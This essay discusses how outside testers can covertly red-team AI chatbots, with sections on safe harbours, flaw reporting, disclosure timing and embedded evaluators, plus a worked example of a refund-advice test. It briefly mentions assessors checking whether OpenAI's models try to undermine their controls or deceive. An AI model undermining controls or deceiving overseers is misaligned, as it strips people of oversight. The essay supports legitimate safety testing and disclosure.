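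After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the new limits ambiguous. That promise is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later ban on unsolicited safety testing. The usage policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, already suited covert testers better. It allowed people to attack its API on purpose, provided they immediately reported any output that broke the policy, so a tester could stay hidden until there was something to report.

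### HackerOne's ready-made safe harbour

HackerOne runs programmes through which outsiders report faults to companies, often for a reward. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. A customer adopts it by changing a setting in its programme, and can then display a banner to tell researchers it has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among HackerOne's customers, but no company that had adopted the safe harbour. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI picks the members of its own testing network and commissions their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year.

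HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A chatbot's failure to give a suicidal teenager a helpline number would fit that definition, though it might not count as a security flaw under the US Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue the researcher or report her to anyone, and exempts her "on a limited basis" from terms that would restrict her testing, but it doesn't expressly promise to leave her account open. She could argue that a company can't fairly suspend her for breaking a rule it has waived, but HackerOne's wording offers much less protection than the technical safe harbour of 2024.

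HackerOne argues that protection should apply by default to all good-faith research that is responsibly disclosed. If protection began only when a researcher accepted the terms and submitted a report, the testing done before then would not be clearly protected. HackerOne also argues that a company should not be able to withdraw protection retroactively, or decide by itself that the research was in bad faith. A flaw report shows the company which of its rules the tester broke, so a company that could withdraw protection after reading the report could use it as evidence in a lawsuit against the tester.

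HackerOne's arrangements don't fully match these arguments. New programmes automatically get its older safe harbour for ordinary security research, but their managers have to select the AI version. The statement also protects only research "reported to us while this program is active". On a literal reading, if a company closed its programme on 1 April, a tester who finished in March but reported on 5 April would have no protection.

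The safe harbour also covers only the systems a programme includes, so a company could display the banner while listing its website and leaving out its chatbot's mode for teenagers. A company can't make promises for its suppliers either. If the bank whose assistant runs on Claude adopted the safe harbour, its promise would not bind Anthropic or Amazon.

Meta could not have relied on the safe harbour for Cannes, even if OpenAI had adopted it. The definition of good-faith research requires a researcher to use the answers mainly to make the tested system or its users safer, but Meta used them for its own purposes and reported nothing to OpenAI. Common Sense Media would have had a good claim, since it sent OpenAI a draft and was clearly concerned with the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could still have objected that good-faith research must avoid harm to individuals, and that invented suicide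 notes burden its reviewers.

### Whether a covert tester can qualify

A covert test can still qualify for HackerOne's protection, because the statement requires a report afterwards but doesn't require notice beforehand. Testing can also stay secret under the conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because an operator can publish rules of engagement, such as a daily limit on prompts and a ban on feigned threats, without knowing who is following them.

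Protecting the account is harder, because an operator can't spare an account it doesn't recognise. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers first register with the operator, using a form that lists their names, affiliations, API key, sensitive topics and timetable. When the operator's software flagged an account, staff would check it against the forms. This would work well for announced research, but the operator would know which traffic to watch.

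The paper also suggests letting universities and nonprofits decide who gets access, as the University of Michigan did for research on Meta's social media data. The company could then no longer favour friendly researchers, but it could still use API keys to trace each organisation's traffic. A special API would also be of little use to testers who need the consumer chatbot. A third possibility is to let the company suspend accounts first and hear appeals later. That preserves secrecy, but the paper's example of a fair timetable for appeals is 30 days, and a month-long test would be over by then.

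A sealed register could fill the gap, though none of these proposals includes one. The tester would file her plan and a list of her test accounts with a university. If the operator suspended an account, it could ask the university whether that account was on the list. The university would answer only yes or no, with a contact number, so the operator would not learn which other accounts were part of the test.

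An operator could abuse the register by asking about every new account until it had the whole list. The university should therefore answer only about accounts that the operator has already suspended, and publish how many times each operator asked. An operator trying to get the whole list would then have to suspend large numbers of real customers. The university would also need to take responsibility for the people it vouched for, as partner organisations would under the 2024 proposal, or attackers would soon look for a university that vouches for people carelessly.

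### What a flaw report contains

A tester who finds a flaw has to report it to the right people in a form they can use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) discusses how third parties should disclose AI flaws. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues worked on building a reporting system, after examining 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

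The 12 existing flaw-reporting systems varied widely. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since sending the evidence could itself be a crime. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. There can be up to 30 fields, of which six are required:

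- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the date and time

Optional fields cover the steps for reproducing the flaw, session identifiers that let the company find the conversation in its logs, statistical evidence, the policy the behaviour breaks, and any plans to publish. Developers told the team they also need to know the model version and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product. The Stanford comparison of chatbots with their APIs shows why the means of access matters.

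Linking and disclosure times for each account that produced no alert could have prevented much of the argument over ChatGPT for Teens.

A reporter can download the finished report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI. There is still little evidence that it works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or companies to repair them sooner.

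### How long to wait before publishing

The custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw comes from software security. The delay gives a company time to write a fix, and customers time to install it, before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

Waiting to publish a flaw makes sense when publication would mainly help attackers. If a tester finds wording that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, ordinary users can do nothing with that knowledge, so a 90-day delay does them little harm. Waiting is harder to justify when a service fails to send parental alerts, because attackers gain nothing from learning about the failure, while parents can start checking on their children themselves that same evening. If the alerts failed in ten emergencies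 a week, parents would still be relying on them in nearly 130 more over a 90-day wait.

When a flaw endangers users, a tester is justified in publishing earlier if the warning would help users protect themselves and give attackers little help. The tester should still contact the operator first, because a company that can fix the flaw in two days will protect more people than a newspaper article would. A few days is usually enough to find out whether the company will fix it. If the details would also help attackers, the tester can publish the warning and withhold the method.

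The operator of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once, without users installing anything, but an AI flaw often has no clear moment of repair. If a chatbot omits a helpline in 26% of replies and an update lowers that to 10%, the operator may consider the flaw fixed while the tester sees a service that still fails one time in ten. The operator and tester should agree on a target rate at the start of the waiting period.

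Flaws shared by several models are the hardest to disclose. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A tester who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's users exposed. If she tells five developers, she has to decide whose repairs to wait for before publishing. Suppose each has an 80% chance of repairing the flaw within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The fastest company may want to announce its repair after three weeks, which would alert attackers to the flaw while the other four models are still vulnerable. And people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the flawed copy indefinitely, so waiting for every copy to be safe would mean never publishing.

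Computer security has organisations that coordinate the disclosure of flaws shared by several companies. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, can notify all the affected companies and negotiate a single publication date. FLARE-AI can route reports there. A tester who finds a shared flaw should notify every company on the same day, set one deadline and extend it only if a company gives a specific reason. Publishing a general description of the flaw on that date, without a working method for exploiting it, would limit the harm to any company that has not yet fixed it.

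### What to withhold

A published report should leave out wording that reliably defeats a safeguard, any dangerous output, and personal information about reviewers or other users. The operator needs most of this to reproduce the flaw, so the tester should send it privately. She can also let an independent expert inspect the full record, so that readers don't have to rely only on her account or the company's.

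An operator that receives every test question can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. A tester with 200 questions could hand over 100 and keep the rest. If the chatbot later gave a helpline in 95% of replies to the disclosed questions but only 75% of replies to the others, the tester would have good evidence that the repair was superficial.

For formal audits, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text among the questions, which could later show whether a model had been trained on them. A covert tester can't get such a promise beforehand, so she has more reason to withhold some questions.

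### Assessors inside the companies

Companies have meanwhile begun giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted evaluators to see the confidential evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

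Redaction can still remove much of the evidence from an independent report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. A covert tester, by contrast, can publish nearly all of her evidence but sees only what a customer sees.

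OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

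Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

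Embedded assessors can examine training and unreleased models, which covert testers can't. But the projects that Apollo Research and Transluce describe don't cover parental alerts or homework modes, and the company knows who the assessors are. Brundage and colleagues say that only the highest of their four levels of audit can rule out serious deception by a company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Covert tests of the finished product will therefore remain useful for some time.

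The two methods could also support each other. An assessor with access to the logs could check whether the operator had treated a covert tester's accounts differently from other customers'. None of the published arrangements provides for this, and the assessor would have to hide the list of the tester's accounts from the operator.

### A list of reasonable safeguards

An operator can reasonably expect most of the safeguards below from a covert tester, but not a request for permission. Some come from published proposals, and others are inferences from the cases.

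| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs the test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated plan, lodged with an outsider | The operator and readers, from a tester who changes the question to suit the results | Some preparation and less freedom to improvise | Longpre and colleagues proposed registration in 2024; lodging the plan outside the company is an inference |
| General notice, without dates or accounts | The operator's chance to object | The operator may improve the service temporarily or forbid the test | Inference from simulated-patient studies |
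| A limit on daily questions | Other customers and the operator's budget | A slower or smaller test | Longpre and colleagues proposed a duty not to disrupt systems; the limit is an inference |
| Stopping before anyone has to act | Staff and bystanders | No evidence about what would have happened next | Inference from the Linux patches and the Princeton emails |
| A sealed list of accounts | Reviewers, who can check a claim that an alarm was a test | Any account the operator asks about loses its secrecy | Inference from the 2024 registration scheme |
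| A prompt flaw report | The service's users | The operator learns some of the questions | Longpre and colleagues in 2024 |
| A chance to correct facts before publication | The operator's reputation | A short delay | Brundage and colleagues, for formal audits |
| Questions held back for a second test | Users, from a superficial repair | The operator has fewer examples to work from | Inference from audits with known questions |
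| The full list of accounts afterwards | The operator's records and staff | The tester can't use the accounts again | Inference from debriefing |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that operators publish explicit permission to test, provide a reporting channel that covers many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. Without these commitments, a tester who hands over her accounts is relying on the company's goodwill.

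### A worked example

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a rail company's chatbot gives older passengers worse advice about refunds for late trains. The company saves money when passengers don't claim, so it has a motive to give known testers better answers. The group can run the test without false identities by recruiting ten volunteers in their thirties and ten in their seventies, who use accounts in their own names with their real birthdates. They ask questions such as "What can I claim if my train is 50 minutes late?" and conceal only their purpose.

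On 1 March the group files a plan with a university's research office, which returns a dated receipt. The plan contains the 20 questions, the scoring rules, the name of a supervisor and a promise to publish the results whatever they are. The group also files a sealed list of the accounts. The same day, it announces on its website that it will test travel companies' chatbots during the year, and gives a telephone number.

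Between 8 March and 2 April each volunteer asks one question every weekday, making 400 in all. That gives 200 answers for each age group, enough to measure the difference between the groups to within about ten percentage points if the answers are independent. Nobody submits a refund claim. If the chatbot offers to transfer a volunteer to a member of staff, the volunteer declines. If it transfers the volunteer anyway, they immediately tell the staff member that this is a test and end the chat.

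Suppose the chatbot mentions the right to a refund in 80% of answers to the younger volunteers and 60% of answers to the older ones. On 6 April the group sends the rail company a flaw report with a draft of its findings. The report includes ten of the 20 questions and the times of ten volunteers' conversations. The group doesn't know whether the fault lies in the model or in the company's instructions, so it asks the company to inform the developer.

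The company gets two weeks to correct mistakes, and the group prints any objection it doesn't accept. A 90-day wait would be hard to justify because the findings wouldn't help an attacker. If the chatbot misleads 30 passengers a day, about 420 will get bad advice in two weeks and 2,700 in 90 days. The group publishes on 20 April and explains plainly how to claim.

In May, after the company announces a repair, the ten volunteers whose accounts it hasn't seen ask the ten questions it hasn't seen, twice each. The older volunteers receive 100 answers. If 80% of those answers now mention the refund, the improvement is real, because the margin of error is at most ten points.

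The next day, with the volunteers' permission, the group gives the company the full list of accounts and conversation times so that the company can remove the test from its customer figures. Holding back half the list until then was acceptable because no one at the company had reason to be alarmed. If the volunteers had feigned a crisis, the group would have had to hand over the accounts involved on the day of the test and find new accounts for the second round.
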